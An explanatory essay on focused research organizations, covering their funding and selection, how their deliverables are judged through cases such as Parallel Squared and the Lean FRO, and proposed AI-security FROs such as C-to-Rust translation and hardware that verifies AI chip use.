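# Focused research organizations judged by tools, datasets and infrastructure instead of papers

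## What a focused research organization is and when a problem needs one

A focused research organization (FRO) is a temporary nonprofit, run much like a startup, that builds one tool, dataset or piece of infrastructure for a whole field of research. It employs its own scientists and engineers full time, works towards a target its founders set at the start, and closes or turns into something else when the work is done. One example, from Marblestone and Gamick's *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (2025), is E11 Bio, which is building an imaging system that should make maps of brain wiring a hundred times cheaper. Its donors are funding the imaging system, though the project may also produce papers.

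According to Winn's *Former MIT researchers advance a new model for innovation*, the idea grew out of conversations among researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), most of whom were mapping the brain in Ed Boyden's laboratory. Two of the researchers, Sam Rodriques and Adam Marblestone, turned it into a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank in Washington. In *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine* (2020), they asked the next US administration to set up 16 such organizations in four years, for about $1 billion.

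### The incentive gap

The case for focused research organizations rests on what existing institutions reward. Universities give jobs and grants for individual credit, which discourages work in which twenty people share one result. Companies are good at teamwork but need something to sell. Neither has much reason to build a public good, which here means a research resource that many people can use but whose builder cannot capture most of its value.

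In a field that lacks a large, clean, open dataset, a junior researcher who spends four years calibrating instruments to produce one will have few papers to show a hiring committee. A company could hire a team to build the dataset, but it would have to charge for access or keep the data to itself, and a dataset behind a paywall is much less useful to the field.

Government money alone does not close this gap, because most of it goes to the same places. Rodriques and Marblestone point out that, outside defence, US agencies mostly pay university labs and companies to do the research, and the researchers keep their employers' incentives. This is largely true of ARPA-type programmes too, named after the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (now DARPA), because a government manager sets a goal and coordinates teams at existing institutions, each working on its own piece.

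The barrier varies by university. Good Science Project's *A Scrappy Complement to FROs* (2024) describes the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which worked on self-driving vehicles under DARPA contracts in the 1980s and gave engineers and project managers their own route to tenure. Chuck Thorpe, who managed some of the early projects, recalled Raj Reddy's instruction that papers and awards did not matter, but "that vehicle has to move down the road." A university can therefore reward people for building things, but Carnegie Mellon needed special promotion rules to do it, and the memo's complaint is about the ordinary rules.

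The memo supports the argument with examples but does not measure how much useful work goes undone. The closest figure came five years later, when Marblestone and Gamick estimated from early surveys of several fields that perhaps 100 to 200 basic capabilities are missing for lack of an organization like this. That is a guess by people whose job is to find such gaps, so it should be discounted somewhat.

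### The standard form and Convergent Research

The memo proposed FROs that would cost $25–75 million over five to seven years. In practice, they have been a little smaller, with 10 to 30 full-time staff and budgets of $20–50 million over three to seven years. A team of twenty with $35 million for five years has $350,000 per person per year for pay, equipment and rent, enough to hire engineers at roughly industry wages. The R01, the standard US grant in biomedicine, provides a single investigator with around $600,000 a year in total, based on figures in *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank.

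Rodriques now treats these numbers loosely. In FAS's December 2025 interview, *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, he called five years of upfront funding a good general guideline and said the mission should decide the form, even if the mission needs three separate projects.

Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded the nonprofit Convergent Research in 2021 to launch FROs, and nearly all the experience with the model so far comes from Convergent. It looks for suitable problems, helps founders turn an idea into a plan, and then acts as the parent organization: it sits on the FRO's board, does some of its human resources work and deals with its donors. It can press a team to change course or help replace its executives. According to its *Get involved* page, Convergent "does not fund FROs directly" but tries to match founding teams with donors in its network. Each project therefore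 needs an outside donor, even if the gift passes through Convergent.

### The selection test

Convergent's guidance and Marblestone's advice to founders, put together, come to a test that a proposal has to pass in roughly this order:

1. Name the bottleneck, meaning a missing capability that holds back many researchers at once.
2. Say what the team will build. A general area, an open question or a strong collaboration is not an answer.
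3. Say who will use it and what they will then be able to do that they cannot do now.
4. Rule out a university lab. The usual grounds are that the project needs many engineers at industry pay, or a great deal of work that nobody can publish.
5. Rule out a startup, by showing that the need to earn money would badly cut down or change the mission.
6. Rule out an ARPA-type programme, by showing that the work is a single system for one team and would suffer if a manager divided it among several institutions.

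Convergent Research advises founders to choose another kind of institution over an FRO if it can do the job without seriously compromising the work. This is because an FRO takes a lot of effort to fund and launch, and venture capital is far more plentiful than philanthropic money for science.

Convergent also lists four near-misses that it often sees. "Do what my lab does, with more money" fails at the university step, and a startup idea with nonprofit funding fails at the next step. A proposal to put twenty excellent researchers in one building and let them follow their own interests doesn't specify what they will build together, so it doesn't use the form's one strength, which is coordinated work. The fourth and most tempting near-miss is a direct assault on the biggest problem in a field. Convergent objects that the work which speeds up everyone else is often unglamorous, and the famous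 problem may not be where the bottleneck is.

Mathematics is a good case for trying the test because it seems an unlikely field for an FRO, since much of it needs only pen and paper. Yet Marblestone told Winn that Convergent had found a software engineering bottleneck there, and it launched an FRO to work on Lean, a language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. Lean already existed and let mathematicians trust one another's proofs, so the FRO's task was to make it better and more dependable, rather than to prove a famous conjecture. The users were mathematicians and, as it turned out, developers of AI systems that prove theorems. A mathematics department has little reason to promote someone for years of work on a compiler. A company that charged for the language would have put off the people whose adoption makes it valuable. And a proof checker is one interlocking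 program, which is awkward to split among five campuses under a government manager.

The startup step is the weakest of these. Marblestone says that billion-dollar companies in AI for mathematics are now emerging partly because of this software, and Convergent Research's *About us* page lists Harmonic, a company in that business, among its funders. Firms with that much at stake might well pay for a proof checker today, but they could hardly have done so when Convergent picked the field, so the answer depends on when one applies the test. It is also easier to conclude that a project passes such a test after the project has succeeded.

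### Spread of the model since 2021

Convergent Research reports that it has secured almost $400 million since 2021 from more than 30 individuals and institutions. Divided evenly among ten organizations, that would be about $40 million each, which is within the standard range, though some of the money goes to Convergent's own surveys and workshops.

The best current count of organizations Convergent has launched is ten, though sources differ. Wu (2023), in *Focused Research Organizations*, reported $50 million in new commitments for two FROs that would double the portfolio to four. The Good Science Project counted six in October 2024. Marblestone counted ten "and counting" in December 2025, and Correa (2026), in *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*, still counted ten in July 2026. Convergent's own "almost a dozen" presumably refers to the same ten. *NSF experiments with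 new kind of science funding*, a 2026 IEEE Spectrum article, rounds up to a dozen and describes Convergent as spending the $400 million, while Convergent says only that it secured the money.

All these counts cover only launches by Convergent, so they leave out Bind Research, a British FRO that works on drug discovery for disordered proteins with initial support from the UK government. They include a few FROs that have since turned into other nonprofits, so fewer than ten still run in their original form. More may come from Britain, where the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a six-month residency run by Convergent. Nearly 100 teams applied and five got in. Marblestone expected one or two new FROs from it in 2026.

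The US government, which the 2020 memo addressed, took five years to act. In December 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, announced a programme called Tech Labs, worth up to $1 billion. NSF (2025) promised independent full-time teams, payment by milestones, and large awards before the end of the 2026 fiscal year. The design draws partly on a proposal by Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress (IFP) for 25 "X-Labs", each funded at $10–50 million a year for seven years. IFP modelled one type of X-Lab on FROs and another on incubators such as Convergent. Even the cheapest X-Lab would cost $70 million over its term, well above what Convergent usually looks for.

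NSF adopted the name X-Labs for its Tech Labs programme in May 2026, as the budget rose to $1.5 billion over ten years. In an interview with Ruiz (2026), *A New Model for Science Funding*, Adam Russell, who runs the programme, traced it to the early discussions of FROs. A chosen team gets up to $1.5 million for nine months of planning. If NSF then approves, the team gets $10–50 million a year for two to three years, with a possible second term on the same conditions.

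So far NSF's X-Labs programme has issued calls for proposals but announced no recipients. *NSF’s $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility, but leaves key questions unanswered* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reported in July that the first planning phase would begin in December and that NSF had not yet written the criteria for moving beyond it. On 3 December 2026, NSF's programme page listed five topics and a January 2027 webinar, but no awards. Deadlines for two of the topics fall in January and February 2027, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF X-Labs Initiative* page. NSF had expected to make large awards in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026.

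It is also unclear how many FROs would qualify. NSF wants teams to go beyond "publications and datasets" and produce commercially viable platforms that private investors can take over. An FRO that plans to give away a dataset does not obviously fit. Rodriques, by contrast, had argued in the FAS interview that such a programme would stand out most from existing efforts if it backed open-source work or work far from any market.

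Some US scientists also object that NSF could pay for X-Labs by cutting its other directorates by as much as 30%, Physics World reports. Correa, who heads FAS and championed the original memo, replies that the money comes from NSF's technology directorate and amounts to about 2% of the agency's total budget.

### Donors and contracts

A project can pass every step of the test and still fail to get funded. Convergent checks whether a donor is interested before it helps the founders write a full technical proposal, and anchoring a new FRO takes a gift of at least $10 million. The test therefore produces a shortlist from which donors choose. If there really are 100 to 200 gaps that suit an FRO, Convergent has launched organizations for between 5% and 10% of them, and nothing in the procedure makes it likely that these were the most important ones. Rodriques more or less concedes this, calling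 the matching of projects with philanthropists "somewhat ad hoc".

Marblestone replies that all of Convergent's FROs went through extensive peer review, and that with more than 30 funders, no single patron's taste decides what gets funded. Convergent has also refused three or four proposals because of their risks to society. These checks help keep out weak or dangerous projects, but they don't help a strong project that no rich person cares about. For such projects, Rodriques looks to federal agencies, which could hold open calls with money set aside in advance. X-Labs is such a call, but NSF picks the topics with US competitiveness in mind, so a team working on an unfashionable bottleneck may still depend on a gatekeeper's priorities.

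The Good Science Project responds to the same shortage of money by proposing a model that needs less of it. It puts the cost of an FRO at $20–100 million and argues that many able founders will never raise that much. Its alternative is named after Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), a firm that two MIT professors founded in the 1940s. Such a firm starts with perhaps a tenth of the capital and pays for its research through contracts, which its leader picks because they advance a longer-term technical plan.

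BBN's history shows how that can work. J.C.R. Licklider left a tenured post at MIT to build up computing at BBN, starting with a $30,000 machine. After the firm bought a second one for $150,000, Licklider and one of the founders won contracts in Washington to use it. One job, a computer system for hospital administration, brought in about $10 million in today's money over three years and paid for work on computers that respond in real time. By the time ARPA wanted a builder for the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, BBN had spent years on related problems, and it delivered the first four nodes within a year.

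The Good Science Project acknowledges that a firm that relies on clients for funding can run out of money after a year or drift into doing whatever clients will pay for. It says a founder who can raise the full sum for an FRO should take it. Its examples, BBN and Carnegie Mellon, are also successes picked with hindsight, and its argument leaves out firms that tried the same thing and folded.

Still, it adds a question missing from the selection test, which is whether anyone would pay for the first piece. An example from Marblestone, extended by the Good Science Project, shows how the answer can vary. If neuroscientists need one complex chip that would solve many of their problems, half a chip is of little use, and an FRO makes sense. If they need a range of simpler chips, a contractor can sell the first and use the income to develop the next. Convergent has moved partly in this direction.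 Marblestone and Gamick say they want ways to start a project with just enough money to work on its first technical problems, and to learn from that work whether it needs a full-sized FRO.

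## Setting deliverables and judging whether they were met

Convergent's early FRO proposals borrowed the practice of setting milestones, or checkable intermediate targets, from DARPA, whose contracts set numerical goals for both the final result and the steps toward it. By 2025 Convergent had dropped the strict version of this practice. Marblestone and Gamick explain that teams could rarely forecast the right milestones years ahead and learned most from things that went wrong in the lab.

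Convergent now advises teams to plan at several levels. The long-term goal, which it calls a North Star, stays in place. Below it are intermediate targets, which are specific but can change, and go/no-go points, at which the team tests the project's premise and may abandon the project. The day-to-day plan is a list of quarterly jobs, some as small as getting a lab manager started or rerunning a set of samples, and the team revises its near-term goals several times a year. Startups plan in much the same way, but they can check their progress against revenue, user numbers or their next funding round, none of which an FRO in its second year is likely to have.

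Convergent Research's *About FROs* page still uses the older language, describing FROs as pursuing "pre-specified, quantifiable technical milestones", with external reviews along the way. The two accounts are compatible if founders fix milestones in the proposal and revise them later, but a donor would want to know which version applies. The definition of progress matters because, according to Convergent Research, donors who join an existing FRO with $1 million or more can often make the gift depend on adequate progress.

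Convergent, the parent organization, addresses the worry about moving targets by acting as "mission control". It holds the team to the few most important milestones and helps it argue for a change of plan when the evidence supports one. This arrangement is reasonable, but Convergent will need many of the same donors for the next FRO, so it has good reason to catch a failing project early and less reason to publicize the failure. Marblestone and Gamick name no FRO that Convergent stopped at a go/no-go point, so an outsider can't tell how strict these points are. The Good Science Project argues that funders should decide in advance what failure rate they want and should acknowledge failures publicly. Even at a 10% failure rate, a portfolio of ten projects would have about one failure to report.

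Fixed milestones can have loopholes. *Predicting Progress* (Wu, 2024) describes how FAS asked outside scientists to review five proposals for FROs in the life sciences, and several reviewers spotted such loopholes. One proposal promised to screen tens of thousands of genes from phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and publish "promising new interactions", which a team could satisfy with very little. A reviewer suggested splitting the milestone into parts, such as building the library, checking that the genes work, testing them against 20 standard phages, and distributing the library to other labs. Wu concludes that founders should not write their milestones alone, because vague ones are easier to meet.

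Reviewers did see value in leaving the method open. Another proposal promised to cut antibiotic resistance by 90% in a 300-gallon tank of fish, without specifying the bacterial strain or delivery method. If one strain proved hard to reach, the team could switch to another and still face the same test. The right compromise seems to be to fix the result and how to measure it, but let the team change its method. If the result has to change too, the team can publish the old target, the new one and the reason. The Lean FRO comes close to this with its public roadmaps. In September 2026 it moved from yearly to six-month plans because its field was changing too fast, and it explained why it would not build a debugger that users often request.

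### Four checks

A judge can check four things about a deliverable:

1. **Release:** people outside the organization can get hold of it.
2. **Specification:** it does what the team promised, by the measure the team promised.
3. **Use:** outsiders rely on it, which is what proof of use means here.
4. **Change:** the field can now do something that it could not do before, and would not have been able to do anyway.

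The first check takes minutes, but the last can take a decade and requires judging what would have happened without the organization. For Marblestone and Gamick, true success means passing the fourth check with a "scaled revolution" like the one in DNA sequencing, where the cost of reading a million bases fell from over $5,000 to less than a penny in two decades. They also call an FRO worthwhile if it at least points towards a new way of working, which is a far easier standard.

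Their 2025 article lists nine FROs with the mission and main result of each. The last column below gives the furthest point each entry supports.

| FRO | Mission | Result reported in 2025 | Furthest point shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivarium | Grow and engineer any microbe | Software that predicts growth recipes from genomes; a tool for recording lab techniques | Release |
| [C]Worthy | Measure carbon captured by the ocean | Software and atlases on carbon removal methods | Release |
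| Dragonfly | Telescope to map faint and dark matter | First light on a prototype | Prototype |
| E11 Bio | Make maps of brain circuits | Methods combining microscopy, protein barcodes and machine learning | Working method |
| EvE Bio | First open map of drug interactions | Largest public dataset of its kind | Release |
| Forest Neurotech | Read and alter brain activity by ultrasound | First human brain imaging with ultrasound on a chip | Demonstration |
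| IMPRINT | Trace disease history in immune cells | Statistical model of how B cells develop | Working method |
| Lean FRO | Infrastructure for computer-checked mathematics | Leading mathematicians and AI developers use Lean | Use |
| Parallel Squared Technology Institute | Single-cell proteomics 100 times cheaper and more accurate | More than 27-fold multiplexing | Part of specification |

Marblestone and Gamick list their results under the heading "contribution/proof of use", but only the Lean entry names an outside user. The other FROs may well have users who aren't listed, since each entry is only a line or two long and most of the FROs were still young.

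EvE Bio clearly passes the release check. It published a dataset of how approved small-molecule drugs interact with human receptor proteins, which could help researchers find new uses for old drugs. Calling it the largest such dataset compares it with earlier ones, but is little evidence of whether EvE covered as many drugs and receptors as it planned. [C]Worthy's work can be compared with an earlier promise. Wu's 2023 collection of proposals describes open-source software for measuring, reporting and verifying ocean carbon, meant to help start a market in carbon removal. [C]Worthy has released software and atlases, and the data nonprofit CarbonPlan helped package and distribute its models. It is still unclear whether anyone who buys or certifies carbon removal relies on them.

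### Parallel Squared and the price of a protein measurement

Parallel Squared Technology Institute (PTI), founded in 2023, works on proteomics, the large-scale measurement of proteins. Its main instrument is the mass spectrometer, which turns protein fragments into ions and separates them by mass and charge. The machine is slow. A batch can take 30 to 60 minutes, and a scientist working around the clock might measure 100 cells in a day.

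*How to Scale Proteomics*, McCarty's account of a visit to PTI's laboratory, describes two ways PTI speeds this up. PTI attaches chemical tags that give each cell's proteins a slightly different mass, so that several cells can share a run. Earlier tags of this type allowed three cells per run, and PTI's allow nine. PTI also loads three batches a few minutes apart and uses software to work out which signal came from which batch. With nine tags and three batches, each run can hold 27 samples.

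The 27-fold gain is relative to running one sample at a time, and the gain over the earlier three-tag method is ninefold. According to the abstracts in bioRxiv's *Parallel Squared Technology Institute* channel, where PTI posts its preprints, the combined method can process over 500 samples a day. With nine tags alone, the team collected 28,359 protein measurements in the time an untagged method took to collect 4,340, or about 6.5 times as many.

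These are large gains in throughput, but PTI's stated goal in the 2025 article is about cost. A PTI job advertisement instead gave the goal as a 100-fold increase in throughput, and Convergent Research's *Parallel Squared Technology Institute* page lists targets without numbers. Descriptions of the result have also shifted. Marblestone and Gamick report 27-fold multiplexing, Marblestone told FAS that "cost-performance" had improved 27 times, and by 2026 Correa wrote that the cost of proteomics had fallen 27-fold. PTI's abstracts give no cost figure.

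Throughput and cost come apart because multiplexing only spreads the cost of machine time. Suppose that machine time makes up 80% of the cost of a measurement and everything else, such as preparing the sample, makes up 20%. These shares are assumed. If machine time becomes 27 times cheaper per sample and the rest stays the same, the new cost as a fraction of the old is

0.80 ÷ 27 + 0.20 ≈ 0.23

which is a fall of about 4.4-fold. Even free machine time would make the measurement only five times cheaper. To reach 100-fold, PTI would have to cut the other costs to less than 1% of the original total.

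Real prices suggest that the assumed split is not far off. CRG's *2026 Price list* (2026), from the Centre for Genomic Regulation in Barcelona, gives its lowest rates as about €94 per hour of machine time and €28 per sample for basic preparation. At one hour per sample, the machine accounts for 77% of the €122 total. If 27 samples share the hour, the total drops to about €31 each, a 3.9-fold saving. But multiplexed samples also need tags, and the centre charges €97 per sample for labelling with a standard commercial set, which raises the total to €128, more than the original cost. These figures don't estimate PTI's costs, since single cells need much less reagent than ordinary samples and PTI's tags may be far cheaper, but they do show why a claim about cost needs a cost measurement. McCarty, who puts current prices at $2 to $50 per cell, expects sample preparation to become the main bottleneck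 as PTI's methods improve.

It is also unclear how much throughput would have improved without PTI. The instrument maker Bruker reports analyzing 1,080 samples a day using nine tags from an existing commercial set, though it tested diluted cell extracts and its method differs from PTI's. Other groups were therefore raising throughput too, and PTI's distinctive contribution may be accuracy or the number of proteins it can detect.

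PTI runs workshops, releases its code and lets outside scientists propose projects in its laboratory, according to MTEC's *Parallel Squared Technology Institute* entry. These efforts should help it win users, but they do not yet prove that others use its methods. On the public evidence, PTI has released working methods and come a good part of the way to its throughput target, but its cost target remains untested.

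### What papers are for

Outsiders can check PTI's claims only because its researchers wrote papers. FROs don't treat publication as the goal, but Convergent lists research papers among the things an FRO might produce, alongside datasets, reagents and training workshops.

Marblestone finds journals too slow to be central while a team is in its active phase, so FROs mostly post preprints. PTI posted six between May 2025 and October 2026. Revised versions of two of the earliest appeared on bioRxiv in late October and early November 2026, about 17 months after the originals, which gives some idea of how long a team could wait for a final version.

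Rodriques goes further, saying that FROs should "publish early and often". He often meets founders who think secure funding frees them to concentrate on their work and forget about publishing, and he strongly disagrees. Publishing early brings feedback sooner, so a team can correct its work sooner. A paper also gives a funder a record of the baseline and method behind a headline number. A funder can learn little about whether an FRO has succeeded by counting its papers, but their contents may be the best evidence available.

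### Lean and the missing counterfactual

The Lean FRO has the strongest evidence of use in the portfolio. It started in July 2023 with a five-year mission to improve Lean and make it self-sustaining, according to Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* page.

Lean FRO chose five measures for its first year. Three tracked growth, and Lean FRO reported that monthly users rose 49%, software packages 372% and university courses 89%. The other two tracked the quality of the tool: the time needed to check a million lines of Lean, and the "Overhead Factor", which is the length of a proof in Lean divided by its length in ordinary prose and was often more than 20. At the end of the year the team was reworking the first of these and looking to replace the second, which it could not calculate reliably. It also acknowledged that its reference manual was unfinished and that it was slow to reply to new users.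 The three growth measures worked, but they were also the ones that outside events could most easily push up.

Outside events helped Lean a great deal. Google DeepMind's system used Lean to reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Harmonic's system reached gold in 2025. In *The State of Lean*, de Moura (2026) counted more than 90,000 installations of Lean's main editor extension since the start of 2024, and listed Microsoft, OpenAI and at least five AI startups among the users. By September 2026, AI-generated proofs were becoming a major use of two of Lean's automation tools, and customers were asking the FRO to bundle tools for AI agents with Lean. Lean easily passes the third check and has a good case on the fourth, since AI systems can now produce mathematics that a computer verifies.

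It is much harder to say how much of this is due to the FRO. De Moura and colleagues published the first Lean paper in 2015, eight years before the FRO existed. Lean's users finished moving Mathlib, their shared library of mathematics, to the current version of the language in July 2023, the month the FRO began. The language, the library and a committed community were therefore already in place, and AI developers might have chosen Lean without the FRO. De Moura also works for Amazon's cloud division, which uses Lean, so some corporate support might have come without Convergent.

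The evidence is better for individual features that the FRO built. It released an automation tool called grind in August 2025, and by January 2026 grind appeared more than 2,800 times in Mathlib. Mathematicians could have written their proofs without grind, so their choice to use it is a fair sign that it helped. The FRO also cut the memory needed to open all of Mathlib from 6 to 3 gigabytes. Even for individual features, though, some of the credit belongs to people outside the FRO. In the release with the largest speed gain that de Moura lists, one outside contributor accounted for 8.1 of the 9.7 percentage points.

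### Upkeep and spin-outs

A programming language needs constant repair, unlike a finished dataset, which can be archived. The Lean FRO merged 1,545 changes in its first year. Lean depends on a kernel of about 8,000 lines of code to check whether proofs are valid, and a serious bug in the kernel could cause Lean to accept false proofs. In September 2026 the team was still adding checks to the kernel after a postmortem on a reported issue.

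Lean FRO's five-year mission ends in 2028, and it hopes to hand Lean to a foundation like those that maintain Linux and the programming language Rust. In July 2025 the donor Alex Gerko gave $10 million, half to a separate initiative for Mathlib and half to the FRO for three years of work on the user interface. The gift helps but does not provide permanent upkeep, and in January 2026 the FRO listed only four donors. Convergent asks each FRO to plan from the start for a long-term home in a foundation, a government body or a company. Lean is likely to be the first difficult test of that advice because so many people now depend on it.

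A company brings a different risk, that donors pay for the uncertain early work and investors own the results. Forest Neurotech is the clearest case so far. Its early backers included Eric Schmidt and Ken Griffin's philanthropic organization, according to Business Wire. Two of its founders, Sumner Norman and Tyson Aflalo, then co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-interface company backed by OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs*. Merge Labs raised $252 million, according to Sourcery's *Merge Labs Raises $252M from OpenAI, Bain, & Gabe Newell*, which still listed Norman as Forest's chief executive.

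These announcements show that people moved from the FRO to the company, but not whether Merge took over Forest's technology, or on what terms. Under Convergent's policy, academics and nonprofits keep free research use of an FRO's intellectual property whatever happens commercially. This covers what the FRO has already invented, but not improvements the same people later make at a company. But getting a brain implant or scanner to patients takes far more money than most donors will give, so a company may be the only realistic route. A fair test for Forest would be whether outside neuroscientists can still get its devices and data at a price they can afford.

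### Independent assessment

Most of the evidence above comes from people with a stake in the outcome. Convergent wrote the portfolio summary, the Lean FRO evaluated itself, and McCarty discloses that Convergent paid for the reporting behind McCarty's article. Correa, who championed the original memo, cites a sceptical essay in *Science* by Pierre Azoulay of MIT, but Azoulay questions government funding for independent labs, not whether existing FROs delivered. No independent evaluation of the running FROs appears to have been published.

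A pilot that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) ran with the forecasting platform Metaculus in autumn 2023 exposed loopholes in milestones. Outside experts reviewed proposals on the assumption that each project would get $50 million over five years. Each proposal had one milestone that the applicants felt confident about and one that was more ambitious. Across 19 completed reviews, the experts thought the ambitious milestones were more likely to fail than succeed, with average chances of success ranging from 34% to 47%, compared with 55% to 88% for the others.

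Reviewers also scored impact on a scale where each extra point means a doubling. In a separate small survey, the average R01 grant, which Wu describes as worth $1–2 million, scored 5.2 for scientific impact and 3.1 for social impact. The ambitious milestones of the three highest-rated proposals scored about 8.2 for scientific impact, or roughly eight times the impact of an R01 for 25 to 50 times the funding. Their social impact was about 20 to 35 times that of an R01. The other two proposals scored much lower on social impact.

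Taken literally, these scores would make FROs look like poor value for science alone and closer to a fair price once social benefits count. But the scores are weak evidence, because each reviewer saw only one proposal, the proposals ran to a page or two plus background material, and many reviewers complained that the proposals lacked the methods needed to judge feasibility. The public could also make forecasts in Metaculus' *FRO Casting* tournament, but every question about success assumed that someone would fund the project by 2025, so those forecasts can't be checked for any proposal that went unfunded.

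## Which AI safety projects have been proposed as focused research organizations

The Lean FRO is already somewhat relevant to AI safety because the Lean language can check proofs about software as well as mathematical proofs. Since 2025, researchers have proposed other FROs whose main purpose is to make AI, or the computers it runs on, more secure. Three of these plans are specific enough to compare, and none appears to have raised enough money for a full FRO.

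| Proposal | What the team would build | Intended users | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Great Refactor | 100 million lines of open-source code, rewritten in a safer language | Maintainers and users of that code | Seeks about $100 million over five years | Idea |
| Hardware-based verification | A prototype device that proves how someone used an AI chip | AI developers, data centres, auditors, governments | Seeks about $30 million over three years | Idea |
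| Formal specification tools | Software that helps people state exactly what a program should do, and check the statement | Engineers and reviewers of AI-written code | Grants for early work and a prototype | In design with Convergent |

### The Great Refactor

The most detailed plan is Institute for Progress' *The Great Refactor* (2025), which calls for an FRO. It concerns C and C++, older programming languages that let a program read or write memory it should not touch. Attackers exploit these memory errors to crash systems or run their own code, and the errors account for around 70% of security vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Rust, a newer language, rules out most of them before a program runs. The bottleneck is labour, because rewriting even a moderately sized library in Rust used to take experts several person-years, and many open-source libraries depend on a handful of volunteers.

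AI can now do much of the translation, so the Institute proposes a team of a few dozen people who would choose important but neglected libraries, translate them with AI, test that the new code behaves like the old, and help users switch. The target is 100 million lines before 2030. The Institute wants to judge the team's success by adoption and effects on security as well as by finished translations.

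The target is very ambitious for a team of that size. The Institute for Progress expects human review to take more time than translation. If 40 people did nothing but review code for five years, at 250 working days a year, each would have to get through

100,000,000 ÷ (40 × 5 × 250) = 2,000 lines

every working day. Few security experts could keep that up, so the plan depends on automated tests that can show that two programs do the same thing. The Institute wants the FRO to build a "validation engine" for this, and admits that a library's existing tests may not be enough.

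The Institute's estimate of $2 billion in savings holds up better. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that each exploited one costs $4.8 million, and that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000. Removing one therefore saves, on average,

0.005 × $4,800,000 + $3,000 = $27,000

At that rate, $2 billion corresponds to about 74,000 memory errors, or one in every 1,350 lines. If attackers exploited only 0.05% of them, the saving would fall to $400 million, still four times the budget. But users save nothing until they install the new code, and the Institute lists slow updating as a problem the project would not directly solve. In this pessimistic case, at least a quarter of the benefit would have to reach users for the project to break even.

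The Institute for Progress also considered a DARPA project, a new government team and a federally funded research centre. It chose an FRO for its independence, access to private money and freedom to change direction as AI improves. These reasons are sensible but don't satisfy the last step of Convergent's test, because separate teams could translate separate libraries. DARPA's TRACTOR programme already funds research on translating C into Rust. The Institute argues that TRACTOR develops new methods, while the FRO would apply the best available ones and work on adoption, which researchers tend to neglect.

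The Institute asks the US government for the full $100 million in one part of its essay and for $50–75 million in another, with companies such as Google and Microsoft covering 30–40% of the total. The proposed project has no team, and its budget is at least twice that of a typical FRO. IEEE Spectrum's *AI Code Transforms C to Rust for Safer Software* lists fundraising among the project's main challenges.

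### Hardware that proves how an AI system ran

Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* addresses a different bottleneck, which is that outsiders can't check most of what a developer claims about a model. If a company says its model passed a safety evaluation, an auditor must either trust the company or ask for the model, which is among the company's most valuable property. Even an auditor who gets the model can't be sure the company won't change it afterwards.

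The proposed device would sit next to an AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, and connect to the data going in and out of the chip. It could then issue a cryptographic statement that a particular model passed a particular test, or that a training run used less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing anything else. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would wipe its secret keys and disable the chip.

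The team would have three years and about $30 million to produce a mature prototype and show that it works in a realistic environment. Industry would then build the device into products, following open specifications. The Institute for Progress leaves open whether an FRO or a DARPA-style programme should do the work. A programme could pay competing teams to try several designs, while an FRO could move faster with one integrated team. An FRO seems the better fit once somebody has settled on a design, because the parts depend on each other. For example, a strong enclosure is no use around a processor that leaks its keys. In either case, outside experts could test the prototype by trying to break it. Showing that the device is used would take longer, because a chip designer would have to adopt it.

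Some of this work has begun on a smaller scale at Atlas Computing, a nonprofit that the applied physicist Evan Miyazono founded in 2023. In *Atlas Computing updates*, Miyazono (2025) announced that Atlas was moving its work on such devices into a company called Earendil, with money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports AI safety projects. Earendil was to write technical designs and manufacturing recipes for the security layers. By August 2025 he had become a research fellow at Convergent, and he told Atlas's supporters that the hardware work and a parallel effort on formal verification both "make more sense" at the scale of an FRO.

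### The ARIA residency

Another hardware team got as far as a full FRO proposal through an ARIA-funded residency that Convergent Research ran in Britain. Applicants to Convergent's *Call for Focused Research Organizations* submitted a five-page proposal, had an hour-long online pitch and interview in April 2025, and attended a finalist day in May. The five teams selected spent the rest of the year on scientific and organizational plans.

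"Hardware for trustworthy AI" was one of five pitch topics in Convergent Research's *UK FRO Residency Symposium*, alongside corals, brain connections, ecological forecasting and environmental intelligence. *One year of Activation Partners* (Shah, 2026) reports that ARIA chose two teams for anchor funding, and the hardware team was not one of them. With only five candidates, this is weak evidence against the hardware idea, and the team could still look for another donor.

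The two winners launched in April 2026, and neither works on AI safety. According to ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026), Meridial is using £14 million to build a microscopy platform that tracks the connections between brain cells in living animals. Researchers now mostly have static snapshots of those connections, so they can't easily see how a drug or a disease changes them. Echo Labs has £7 million to combine large-scale measurements of ecosystems with machine-learning models that forecast how the ecosystems will change. Its intended users are people who manage or study nature.

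Convergent Research (2026) describes both awards as initial, and each is smaller than the usual FRO budget. The residency launched two British FROs, exceeding the goal of at least one set in Convergent Research's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* (2025). These bring Convergent's total to twelve, including the ten earlier US launches counted by ARIA. Correa's count of ten in July 2026 presumably covers only the US organizations.

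### Tools for writing specifications

Miyazono's other plan concerns formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software or hardware meets a written specification. Atlas Computing's *Sourcing owners for neglected AI risks* describes an FRO that Miyazono is designing with Convergent to build tools that generate and validate such specifications. AI systems can write code much faster than people can check it. A proof could replace much of that checking, but only if someone first states precisely what the code should do.

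A program that sorts a list of numbers shows how this can go wrong. Each row below adds a condition to the specification.

| Specification | A bad program that meets it |
|---|---|
| No number in the output is smaller than the one before it | Always return an empty list |
| Also, the same values appear in the input and the output | Turn 3, 1, 1 into 1, 3 |
| Also, each value appears equally often in both | None, since any program that meets this sorts correctly |

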